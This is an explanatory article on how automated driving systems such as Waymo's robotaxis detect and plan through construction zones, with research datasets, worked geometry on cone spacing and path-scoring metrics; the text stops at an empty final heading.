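# How autonomous vehicles handle construction zones, human traffic directors and unmarked parking

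## Why some road scenes have to be interpreted

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within stated limits. The best-known vehicles that use one are robotaxis, passenger cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis in the United States. In February 2026, it had 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

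The stated limits are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the state's utilities commission, records that the DMV approved a larger domain that includes San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025.

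An ADS can follow lane markings, signals and a stored map for most of the driving inside its domain. In some scenes, these are all present but wrong, or are missing, and the driver has to work out what is expected.

### Three scenes

When a road crew closes a freeway lane, a slanting row of cones may cross the lane and then run alongside it while the painted lines still lead straight into the works. A human driver pays little attention to the paint. The driver understands that someone put the cones there to keep the lane empty, probably because people are working in it, and that the gaps between them are not openings for traffic. The ADS has a list of small objects and their positions, lane lines that its cameras detect clearly, and a map that shows the lane as open. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes with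 active construction, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator). A passenger on Highway 101 that month recalled that his car went through the cones and then sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

At a junction, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. A human driver infers that the officer overrides the light, that the wave is meant for this lane, and that an order to stop or go stands until the officer changes it, even if a passing lorry briefly blocks the driver's view. An autonomous vehicle detects a red light where its map places one and a person in the road moving an arm, and has to infer the rest. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*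 (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its fleet's software in November 2026 after a collision in which a vehicle had followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Hogan describes a harder case in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, where the person waving cars through the red light may not be an officer.

The last scene is far more common. A passenger wants to get out on a narrow street or in a gravel lot, with no line or sign marking where to stop. A human driver looks for a spot that leaves driveways clear and lets the passenger step out away from traffic. The driver also judges how long the drivers behind will wait, which is probably half a minute while someone gets out with shopping, but not three minutes. The ADS has only a destination point, a kerb line and some free space. Automated parking is an older and easier problem. *A Survey of Reasoning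 in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mostly geometry, in which the car senses the position and boundaries of a space, then plans a series of movements into it. Without those boundaries, geometry can still determine whether the car fits, but not whether the spot is a reasonable place to leave it.

Construction zones were an early concern for automated driving. Marshall's Wired article *Why Self-Driving Cars Can't Even with Construction Zones* (2017) called them dynamic and chaotic, hard for people and harder for driverless cars, and reviewed efforts by carmakers and the US Department of Transportation to address the problem. The National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026) reports that people in the field still consider road works challenging for automated vehicles.

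### From sensor data to motion

The traditional design for an ADS is a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control, starting with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company uses three kinds. Lidar measures distance with laser light to give the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

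Perception merges these streams into a list of objects, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cone), a position, a size and a velocity. Prediction estimates the paths each moving object may take over the next few seconds. Planning generates possible paths for the vehicle, rejects those that would cause a collision or break a rule, and selects one of the rest. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats.

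A small research system shows what the planning step can look like in numbers. Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, describes software that drives a car in a simulator and repeats its cycle 20 times a second. Each time, the planner draws up to six candidates: stay in lane, shift a little to the left or right, change lane to the left or right, or stop. It strikes out any moving candidate whose distance *d* from some object is too small, that is, where

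*d* < *w* + *m*(*v*) + *o*

Here *w* is half the car's width (0.93 m), *o* is half the object's width, and *m*(*v*) = 0.40 + 0.05*v* is a safety margin in metres that grows with the speed *v* in metres per second. At the system's cruising speed of 8.3 m/s the margin is 0.82 m, so the middle of the car has to stay at least 1.75 m plus half the object's width away from any object.

That inequality has no term for a closed lane. It treats a cone as an object with a certain width, and a row of cones spaced far enough apart as a series of gaps. A planner can also have a rule about rows of cones, but an engineer has to write that rule or the software has to learn it, and the perception system has to recognise the row.

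Waymo's vehicles also carry a high-definition map, a detailed stored record of lanes, signals and kerbs. Waymo calls it a "prior", an expectation that fresh sensor data can override. The map helps when visibility is poor, and it frees the onboard computer to process whatever has changed, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. According to the National Academies, vehicles with such maps depend much less on the quality and consistency of road markings and signs. But the map describes the road as it was at the last update. Waymo updates its maps continuously, but they can still be out of date because a crew can set out cones in a few minutes.

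Each scene removes something this pipeline depends on. Perception sorts objects into classes that developers chose in advance, and the label "pedestrian" is true of a police officer but omits the officer's authority to direct traffic. The coned lane makes the map wrong. At the junction, a red light doesn't mean stop while the officer is waving traffic through. Prediction also becomes less reliable because it relies on how road users usually behave, while drivers near a closure cross solid lines and drivers behind a stopped robotaxi cross the centre line to pass it.

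Yu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in automated driving is moving from perception to reasoning, though they add that nobody has fully solved perception and that weak reasoning can amplify its errors. Recorded failures can be hard to attribute to one or the other. Waymo told NHTSA that in the May freeway events its software wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

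### One network or several

A pipeline loses information each time one stage passes its output to the next. Yu and colleagues list this among the basic limitations of pipelines, along with heavy reliance on predefined rules and brittleness in ambiguous scenes. If perception reduces the officer to a box labelled "pedestrian" with a position and a speed, the planner never receives the officer's wave and cannot recover it, however sophisticated the planner is.

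End-to-end systems try to avoid relying on categories defined in advance. A single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, and training determines what information it keeps along the way. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. Engineers don't have to define "closed lane" as a category if the network can learn from examples how drivers respond to a row of cones. But the network needs those examples, and when the car does something odd, engineers have no list of objects to inspect. This makes it hard to find out whether the network failed to detect the cones or detected them without treating them as relevant.

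Waymo has moved from many small specialised models to a few large ones, but not to a single network. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design whose parts exchange rich learned representations, so that training can adjust the whole chain at once, but also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate validation layer, which Waymo calls non-negotiable, tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo is arguing for its own product here, and the cars that drove between the cones were Waymo's, so the mixed design clearly does not prevent such errors by itself, though those failures do not show that an end-to-end system would have stayed out. The validation layer must also take account of the officer, because a check for running red lights would otherwise block the correct move.

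Many developers now add a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text together and can describe or reason about a scene. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a car that checked only for free space would drive through, but the VLM can indicate that the car should turn round or take another route. The VLM is also meant to help with police hand signals.

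Waymo finds VLMs too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it uses them for hints while faster components drive. Pal ran a compressed model on one consumer graphics card and measured between 8.4 and 24 seconds per answer, with a median of about 11. The model's plans reach only 6.4 seconds ahead, so a typical answer arrives after its plan has expired. A car moving at 8.3 m/s travels about 90 metres while waiting for that answer. Better hardware will shorten the delay, but an officer's wave may last only two seconds.

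### Novel and ambiguous

A road scene can be hard for an autonomous vehicle because it is novel, meaning the system has not encountered it before, or because it is ambiguous, meaning it is familiar but has more than one reasonable interpretation. Writers often conflate these two difficulties, though they call for different remedies.

The traffic break is a good example of novelty. In this manoeuvre, police cars hold back all the lanes of a freeway so that a crew can clear debris. Hogan, who had never heard of it before moving to California, saw patrol cars weaving across the road with their lights on and stayed behind them. He had no rule for it, but he could guess what the police wanted. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo vehicle came up to a traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November 2026 and edged towards an opening beside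 the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. There is no public information on whether Waymo's software had encountered a traffic break before, so calling the scene novel for the software is a guess, though a natural one.

By contrast, the fleet has encountered unmarked drop-offs many times. Every ride has a pick-up and a drop-off, so 400,000 rides a week means about 800,000 stops, and even a small share of those without a marked space is a large number. The vehicle still has to judge which of several acceptable spots is right at that moment, given the traffic behind it.

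Machine learning makes a related distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the example of an object that was absent from the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when a distant object returns only a few lidar points. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also counts confusion between classes as aleatoric, and gives the example of huskies, which are dogs but look a lot like wolves.

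Novelty corresponds fairly well to epistemic uncertainty. The particular danger of novelty is that a model may misread a scene without giving any sign of uncertainty. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, found that planners extrapolated overconfidently in scenes unlike their training data. The researchers built a planner that estimates its own epistemic uncertainty and can query an expert driver when no course looks safe. It recovered in some of the unfamiliar scenes but not all of them.

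Ambiguity fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty less neatly, because sharper sensors may not reduce it. The car can have a perfect view of the officer's arm and still be unable to determine whether the wave is for its own lane or the next one. More training data would only confirm that both are common. The car needs more evidence about what this officer means now, such as a second gesture, eye contact with another driver, or the car alongside starting to move. Without that evidence, it can wait or ask a remote human. A detector for unfamiliar scenes would not help, because an officer at a junction is a familiar sight.

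An event can be both novel and ambiguous. When a vehicle encounters its first traffic break, the situation is new, and it's also unclear at first whether the patrol car is blocking the road or just changing lanes.

### The long tail

Vehicles keep meeting novel scenes because road situations have a long-tailed distribution. A few kinds make up nearly all driving, but there are so many rare kinds that together they are common. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a project that turns dashcam videos of work zones into simulations, notes that this tail exists even within a fixed operational design domain. It sorts rare cases into rare objects, rare layouts, rare weather and light, and rare behaviour, which includes manoeuvres that are "illegal" but correct, such as driving through a red light when an officer waves the vehicle on.

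A developer can avoid some of these scenes by limiting where its cars drive. In November 2026 Waymo stopped its cars from driving on US freeways, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars therefore don't have to handle freeway closures for now, but they still encounter cones and police officers on city streets, and a taxi sometimes needs to stop at unmarked kerbs to be useful.

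A large fleet meets even rare situations often. Suppose a situation comes up once per million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would expect to meet it once in a century, while a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet it about four times a week. If the encounters are independent, the chance of a week without one is *e*⁻⁴, just under 2%. A situation ten times rarer would still come up about every two and a half weeks. If there are a thousand different situations that rare (an invented but plausible number), the fleet would meet one of them about 400 times a week.

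Waymo's mileage had not changed much by the autumn, when El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported 50 million miles a quarter, or a little under four million a week. But Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles, by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). If mileage grows in proportion, a situation that occurs once in a million miles will occur about 20 times a week, and a system that handles it no better than today's will fail five times as often.

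Even a low failure rate can be too high. According to figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's vehicles had eleven closed-lane incidents on freeways from 1 October to 9 November 2026. At four million miles a week, that is roughly one incident per two million miles across all the fleet's driving, and the rate would be higher if only freeway miles were counted. The California DMV called this an imminent hazard to public safety and barred the cars from the state's freeways.

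These situations are scarce as training examples, though. *Dash2Sim* points out that each extra hour of fleet driving mostly adds more common scenes. Collecting a thousand examples of something that happens once per million miles takes a billion miles, or nearly five years at four million miles a week. Work zones are a partial exception because they are common, even though each one is unusual. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of 20,000 difficult driving clips, software scored candidates for difficulty, and human experts then confirmed about 82% of those that passed. Work zones and other roadworks made up so much of the dataset that the researchers ran a separate check with roadworks capped at a fifth of the training clips.

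## Recognising a work zone and reading its temporary layout

A work zone is a stretch of road that construction or maintenance has altered. Human drivers often recognise one from a single orange sign, but an ADS must separately work out whether there is a work zone, where it begins and ends, which cones and barrels form one edge, what the temporary signs and arrow boards require, and which painted lines no longer apply.

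### The standard layout and real sites

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the rules for marking work zones in *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), Part 6 of the national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. Wisconsin DOT's state edition, also titled *Temporary Traffic Control*, lists four parts of a standard zone in the order a driver reaches them.

- **Advance warning area:** Drivers see signs about the works ahead. The last sign stands about 100 feet (30 metres) before the next area on a slow city street and 1,000 feet (300 metres) or more before it on a freeway, according to Roundabout Tech's *TTC Zone Warning Signs*, an online copy of the manual.
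- **Transition area:** Traffic leaves its normal path, usually along a taper, which is a slanting row of cones or barrels that gradually closes a lane.
- **Activity area:** The crew works here, with a row of devices between them and the traffic.
- **Termination area:** Drivers return to their normal lanes.

On fast roads, the usual US formula for the length of a taper that closes a lane is *L* = *W* × *S*, where *L* is the length in feet, *W* the lane width in feet and *S* the speed limit in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs 780 feet, or about 240 metres. A common rule limits the gap between cones in the taper, in feet, to the speed limit in mph. Thirteen cones 65 feet apart would therefore close this lane, each standing one foot further across than the one before, so no single cone looks like much of an obstruction.

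FHWA acknowledges that each work zone is different and that its typical layouts do not cover every situation. On a quiet road, a short job may need only flashing lights on a maintenance vehicle, a few signs or a single flagger (a worker who directs traffic), so a work zone may have no taper or cones. Under the manual's definition, reproduced in Roundabout Tech's *Temporary Traffic Control Elements*, a work zone runs from the first warning sign or the flashing lights on a vehicle to an END ROAD WORK sign or the last device. If there is no such sign, a vehicle can infer that it has passed the last cone only after driving some way without seeing another.

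Old lane lines are a particular problem. FHWA wants crews to remove or cover markings that contradict the intended path, but on shorter jobs it lets them leave permanent markings visible and use other devices to emphasise the path. Cones that cross a solid white line may therefore be correctly placed. Wisconsin DOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, the state's edition of Part 5 of the manual, warns that automated systems can position the vehicle wrongly after misreading half-removed lines or the scars that removal leaves in the road surface.

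In Germany, colour helps a vehicle identify the current lines, because yellow temporary lines override white ones. Colour helps much less in the United States, where temporary lines are white or yellow like the permanent ones, as a comparison of six regional standards in *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) shows. An American vehicle may have to work out from the cones which of two white lines is current. Warning signs at road works are orange diamonds in the United States and yellow triangles in China, while Germany, Austria and Switzerland use their ordinary white triangles with a red border.

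### Detecting the devices

Object detectors learn from images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, and they tend to miss kinds of object that were rare in those images. Work zones are rare in ordinary driving datasets. *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 19 of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, include one. When Shi and Rajkumar set out the problem of detecting unmapped work zones in *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they had to add their own labels to nuScenes before they could run tests.

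In *ROADWork*, Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assembled a much larger collection. They photographed work zones around Pittsburgh, then used software to pick about 100,000 candidates from 45 million frames of dashboard video and chose 5,078 of these by hand. They also added images from other sources. The dataset has 4,375 thirty-second videos from 18 US cities and 9,650 annotated images. The annotations cover 15 kinds of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards.

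The researchers first tested "open-vocabulary" models, which are supposed to find any object a user names without special training. They scored the models by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model finds objects, outlines them and avoids false detections. The best open-vocabulary model scored 4.2. After training on ROADWork, Mask R-CNN, a 2017 detector, scored 29.9 and the newer Mask DINO scored 36.4. Mask DINO's score rose to 39.0 when the researchers used software to copy labels from annotated frames to later frames of the same videos.

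The score of 39 is low partly because the scoring requires exact outlines, which a car rarely needs. When the researchers accepted any outline that overlapped the true one by at least half, the score rose to 58.8. Mask DINO scored only 22.1 on small objects, compared with 55.0 on large ones, which is more worrying because a cone far down a freeway looks small in the image.

A detector's performance also depends on location. The trained detector found work zones in photographs from Europe and Asia, although all its work-zone training images came from the United States. But barriers and other devices look different from one US city to the next, and Ghosh and colleagues measured a gap of 7.4 AP between cities even with a method for adapting a detector to a new place. A developer entering a new city would be wise to retest its detector there.

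Detecting devices doesn't establish that there is a work zone, since a cone may be standing in a car park. Ghosh and colleagues define a work zone as activity that changes the road network and the traffic rules. To search image archives, they used a simpler test, counting an image if it has at least three work-zone objects, of at least two kinds, covering at least 10% of the picture. With this rule, their detector found 411 work-zone images in BDD100K, another driving dataset, compared with 32 for an open-vocabulary model. About 85% of the images their detector picked were correct.

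That rule works for an archive but would be a bad one for a moving car. A taper 200 metres away would fail the test because it fills far less than a tenth of the picture. A lane closed only with cones would also fail, however many cones there were, because it has only one kind of object.

VLMs might recognise the scene as a whole. The VLM LLaVA scored 9.9 before training on ROADWork and 42.7 afterwards on SPICE, which measures how well the objects and relationships in a description match those in a human reference. The trained model sometimes described objects that weren't there. Giving it a detector's list of objects reduced these errors and raised the score to 46.6. These gains probably overstate the improvement in understanding, because a single annotator wrote all the reference descriptions in a standardised vocabulary, and a model could gain points just by learning that person's wording.

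In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even frontier VLMs could detect work-zone objects and still predict paths far from the one the human driver took. The researchers attribute this to patterns learned in training, which lead the models to reason from traffic lights and pedestrians instead of the cones that define the path. If they are right, better detection alone won't solve the problem.

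### Reading signs and arrow boards

The signs in ROADWork carry 360 different texts and 62 kinds of graphic. Some signs apply only to pedestrians or delivery vehicles. Another, which says a Burger King is closed during construction, is relevant to a robotaxi only if its passenger is going there.

Ghosh and colleagues compared Glass, a network built to read text in photographs, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general-purpose models that have since been superseded. Glass read 56% of words correctly, GPT-4o 12% and Gemini under 5%. Gemini's output included 94% of the characters on the signs, but only about 15% of its output was correct, so its main weakness was extra text. The researchers then used a detector to find each sign, enlarged that part of the image threefold and passed it to Glass. This raised word accuracy to 60%. For signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy rose from 13%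 to 32%, which is still too low to rely on.

That can leave little time. By a rough calculation, on a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, a sign 1.2 metres across appears less than 32 pixels wide beyond about 62 metres. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in just over two seconds. A longer lens would help, and so would recognising the sign by its shape and colour before the text is legible.

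Cameras can misread arrow boards, which are panels of lamps that flash an arrow towards the open lane, because a single image may catch the lamps in the dark part of their cycle. LEDs also pulse too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can record some of them as off. Wisconsin DOT lists the refresh rate of electronic signs among the things that can confuse automated systems. A vehicle therefore has to combine several frames before it classifies a board as off.

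Passengers have posted videos of such failures in a commercial self-driving car, and Ghosh and colleagues reproduce two. In one, the car missed a DETOUR sign with a left arrow, and in the other, it did not change its planned path for an arrow board. Passengers tend to post failures rather than uneventful rides, so these clips don't show how often the errors occur.

### Joining cones into a boundary

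When cones run along the edge of a closed freeway lane, crews can space them twice as far apart beside the activity area as in the taper. On a 65 mph freeway, the gaps can be 130 feet, or about 40 metres. If traffic slows to 8.3 m/s, an autonomous car may evaluate a change into the empty lane.

By Pal's clearance rule, the middle of the car must stay 1.75 m plus half a cone's width, or about 1.93 m in all, from each cone at this speed. The gap therefore has to be at least 3.86 m wide when measured across the car's path. If the car crosses the row at an angle θ, the available width is 40 sin θ, so the condition is

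40 sin θ ≥ 3.86, or θ ≥ 5.5°

A lane change that moves the car 3.6 metres sideways in four seconds has an average angle of about 6.2°. The car would pass between the cones with its full safety margin, and a check for collisions with individual objects would allow the move.

At 65 mph the same check would reject it. The margin grows with speed, so the required angle rises to about 8.5°, while a five-second lane change averages only 1.4°. The row begins to look open when traffic slows, as it often does at a lane closure. Putting the cones closer together helps, because at 20-metre spacing the slow car would have to cross at 11°. Wisconsin DOT suggests that agencies consider closer spacing or wider reflective material to help automated vehicles at night and in bad weather, and Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) repeats this for California. The advice is optional in both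 documents.

The vehicle needs to treat the row of cones as a continuous line, but it cannot do this reliably from the distance between cones alone. In this example, a rule based on distance has to join cones 40 metres apart to close the gaps. If another row runs along the far side of the open lane, only about 3.6 metres away, the rule would also join the two rows and block the lane that traffic should use.

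A related error affects a published method that encloses each group of devices in a convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that contains them all. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *WZPlanner* that this method can merge objects from opposite sides of the road into one boundary and make a drivable corridor appear blocked.

A better rule would also consider the direction of the row, because a cone straight ahead is more likely to be the next in the row than a nearer one off to the side. But a crew may deliberately leave an opening for an exit ramp or for its own lorries, and a rule that always continues the row would treat that opening as closed. Signs, arrow boards and the cars ahead can help distinguish an exit from an ordinary gap.

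Sahu and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the boundary directly from images. For this they built a dataset of 149,478 simulated and 5,178 real frames, with lane lines and work-zone edges labelled separately. Seen from above, such an edge can be written as a cubic curve

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³

where *x* is the distance ahead and *y* the distance to the side, valid over a stated range. The curve has no gaps between cones. It also has limits, because a cubic can change its direction of bending only once. One curve can follow a lane that shifts left, but it can't accurately follow a lane that shifts left and then back again, so a longer zone needs several curves. The network can also draw a line across a real opening, and then the planner would treat an open exit as closed.

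### Placing objects in three dimensions, by day and by night

ROADWork's main images come from phones, so they cannot show how accurately a car with lidar would locate a barrier. *Workzone3D* (2026) added lidar and three-dimensional boxes around cones, barrels and similar devices. WorkIng, which Xie and colleagues released in October 2026, also includes the surrounding traffic. The researchers drove a car with six cameras, a 128-channel lidar and centimetre-accurate positioning through a German motorway site where a full closure of one carriageway had forced all traffic into a crossover. They recorded the site by day and by night, about a week apart. They collected more than 12,000 frames over 32 km of driving, and annotators drew 227,399 boxes in them, about 69,000 of which are around barriers and other work-zone equipment.

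Xie and colleagues also built 24 simulated scenarios. They started with six layouts:

- one closed lane
- several closed lanes
- half the road closed, with oncoming traffic alongside
- work in the middle of the road
- a sideways lane shift
- work on the shoulder

Each layout has a version with a clear view and one where a vehicle ahead hides the signs, and each version has a mirror image. The simulator can swap the signs, barriers and line colours to match the standards of Australia, China, the Nordic countries, the United States, most of Europe, or the German-speaking countries.

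They then trained three detectors on different combinations of data and tested all of them on real clips from the motorway site. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, first for day and then for night. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre.

| Detector and sensors | Trained on the motorway site | Trained on ordinary driving | Trained on simulation | Trained on all three |
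|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, lidar | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| PETR, cameras | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| BEVFusion, both | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.88 |

Lidar made locating objects much more accurate. By day, PETR, which used cameras alone, misplaced the objects it found by an average of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.21 metres for CenterPoint, which used lidar. A 1.86-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.87 metres to spare on each side. But much of PETR's error is probably along the line of sight, where cameras judge distance badly, and such errors matter less for staying in a lane than sideways errors.

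Xie and colleagues conclude that general driving data is not enough for work zones. The table supports this but may exaggerate the difference, because all the training and test clips show the same 6 to 7 km corridor, although they came from separate parts of the recording. A detector trained on those clips was therefore tested on the same site's barriers and surroundings. Nobody knows how well it would work at a different German site, let alone an American one.

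The night scores also leave out pedestrians, because the night recording has only 39 pedestrian boxes, all of the same two people, so the dataset can't show whether these detectors would find workers after dark. In daylight, the camera-only detector scored 0.12 on pedestrians, while the lidar detector scored 0.71.

Simulated data was nearly useless for training on its own, but adding it to real data improved all three detectors. It also raised Mask DINO's score on the American photographs in ROADWork from 38.0 to 43.2. Xie and colleagues did not test whether American-style simulated signs helped more than the others.

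### Noticing that the map is out of date

An ADS can check its map by predicting what its sensors should detect at its current position and comparing the prediction with what they detect. If the sensors don't detect a mapped lane line, a lorry may be hiding it, so the system needs evidence from several moments and angles before it concludes that the line has gone.

Checking painted lines against the map detects repainted or removed lines, but it can miss a newly coned lane because the painted lines there still match. The system also has to look for things the map lacks, and to treat a row of cones as a change to the road rather than as clutter.

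The vehicle then needs something else to follow. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier system that switches between following the map, the lane lines and the work-zone boundary. Engineers can easily inspect the rules for switching, but the vehicle still has to choose the right mode. Following the lane lines makes sense if a crew has painted new ones, but it is dangerous if the old ones lead into the works.

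Kodiak's *Navigating construction*, an older post from the self-driving lorry company, describes a way to share such discoveries. When a Kodiak lorry detects a new work zone, it can steer by lane markings instead of the map, update the map and send the change to the rest of the fleet. Kodiak's maps contain relatively little detail, so the updates are small enough to send over the air. In the company's example, a lorry passed a row of painted dots in the middle of its lane, possibly the remains of an old line. That lorry already had an updated map of the site, so the example does not show how the system would have performed in the first lorry to arrive.

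To share what it has detected, a vehicle has to convert it into global coordinates. *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026) provides about 1,300 real and 8,500 simulated frames for this task, with the global position of each labelled object. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that combines camera detections with lidar data and groups the results into an outline of the whole site.

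A fleet can't report a closure before one of its vehicles gets there. If a vehicle passes every half-hour, a new closure will be in place for an average of 15 minutes before the fleet can discover it. The map can become wrong again when the crew moves the cones or goes home.

### Telling the vehicle in advance

Road agencies could instead publish their closures in the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) format, whose development the US Department of Transportation led. An entry can include where a work zone is, when it starts and ends, and which lanes it affects. It can also show whether someone has verified the position and times or only estimated them, which matters because a feed based on a construction schedule may list work that rain has postponed.

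Connected equipment can make the feed match the road more closely by reporting from the site, so the feed doesn't depend on the schedule. A connected arrow board transmits its position and the arrow it is displaying, and connected cones can mark the ends of a closure. But a flat battery or a poor mobile signal can stop a device from transmitting, and a board that a crew tows away while it is still on could report a closure that moves down the road. Ordinary satellite positioning can also be wrong by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane, so a device may show that there is a closure nearby without reliably showing which lane it affects.

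The manual and Kodiak's post contain little evidence of how well advance notice works, and neither gives figures for coverage or accuracy. Wisconsin DOT says messages from roadside equipment can complement a vehicle's own recognition of a work zone, but its guidance does not require agencies to provide them.

Incomplete coverage limits what a vehicle can infer from a feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of road stretches have a work zone, and that the feed lists 60% of these and wrongly lists 0.5% of the clear stretches. A listing then raises the chance of a work zone on that stretch from 2% to about 71%, while the lack of a listing lowers it only to about 0.8%. The vehicle therefore has good reason to slow down, look for cones and perhaps choose another route when a stretch is listed, but it should not ignore cones that its sensors have detected just because the stretch is unlisted.

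If the feed lists a closure that does not exist, a vehicle may take a needless detour, or leave an open lane and hold up the traffic behind. When a closure is missing from the feed, the vehicle has to recognise it with its own sensors, as it would without a feed.

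## Planning a path through a work zone

Once a vehicle has estimated where the temporary edges run, it has to choose a speed and a path between them. On an ordinary road, it can follow the middle of the painted lane. In a work zone, the right path may cross a solid line or use the oncoming lane, and the estimated layout may be wrong.

### Crossing lines and borrowing lanes

If a planner rejects every path that crosses a solid line, the vehicle may have to stop at a coned-off lane and block the road. A developer can instead penalise crossing the line. If the penalty equals 20 seconds of waiting, the vehicle will wait 20 seconds and then go round. But it would also pull out around a queue at a red light, so the penalty should drop only when the vehicle has recognised a closure. The vehicle can then get stuck if it misses a closure, or cross a line it should respect if it detects a closure that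 isn't there.

An autonomous vehicle must also see far ahead before it uses the oncoming lane. Suppose roadworks block 40 metres of a two-way street, and the vehicle needs another 10 metres at each end to move across and back. At 5 m/s, it spends 12 seconds on the wrong side. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 160 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs about 220 metres of clear road before it pulls out. At 8.3 m/s it needs about 157 metres, but it passes the workers faster.

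On a freeway, the difficulty is finding a gap in traffic before the lane ends. *Capability spotlight* (Li, 2022), a company statement from the self-driving lorry developer Aurora, lists nine steps for passing a closed right-hand lane. The lorry detects the signs, recognises that the lane is ending, slows to the temporary limit, decides to change lanes, finds a gap, moves over, passes the works, decides to move back and speeds up again. At 65 mph, the lorry may reach the start of the taper only ten seconds after the last warning sign, and the taper takes another eight. Aurora's lorries are over 50 feet (15 metres) long and need a large gap. If none opens in that time, the lorry has to slow down or stop.

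Aurora's planner treats a row of cones as a solid barrier, and it can steer the lorry partly out of its lane to avoid a cone that sticks into the lane. It revises its decisions about ten times a second, which helps when the first estimate of the layout is wrong, as long as the lorry still has room to brake or change lanes once the estimate improves.

### Scoring a planned path

Researchers usually score a planned path by comparing it with the path a human drove in the same place. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points on the two paths:

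ADE = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*‖, summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *p̂ₜ* is the planned position at time step *t*, *pₜ* is the recorded position, and *T* is the number of steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the last step.

Suppose a driver passes a cone with the centre of the car 1.5 metres from the centre of the cone. One plan matches the driver's position after one, two and four seconds, but after three seconds, when the car is beside the cone, the planned position is 0.6 metres closer to the cone than the driver's. The plan's average displacement error (ADE) is (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.15 metres, and its final displacement error (FDE) is zero. However, a car 1.86 metres wide touches a cone 0.36 metres wide when their centres are 1.11 metres apart. This plan brings the centres within 0.9 metres of each other, so the car hits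 the cone.

A second plan follows the driver's line exactly, but at 6 m/s instead of 8. It never gets closer to the cone than the driver did, but it falls 2, 4, 6 and then 8 metres behind, so its ADE is 5 metres. The plan that hits the cone scores better, with an ADE less than a thirtieth of that.

Much of the research on work zones uses ROADWork, which records paths as positions in an image, so researchers measure path errors in pixels. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sideways error of one metre is about 166 pixels at a distance of 10 metres but only 33 pixels at 50 metres. Pixel scores can rank planners on the same test, but they don't measure how many metres a car would be from the cones.

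### Learning paths from examples

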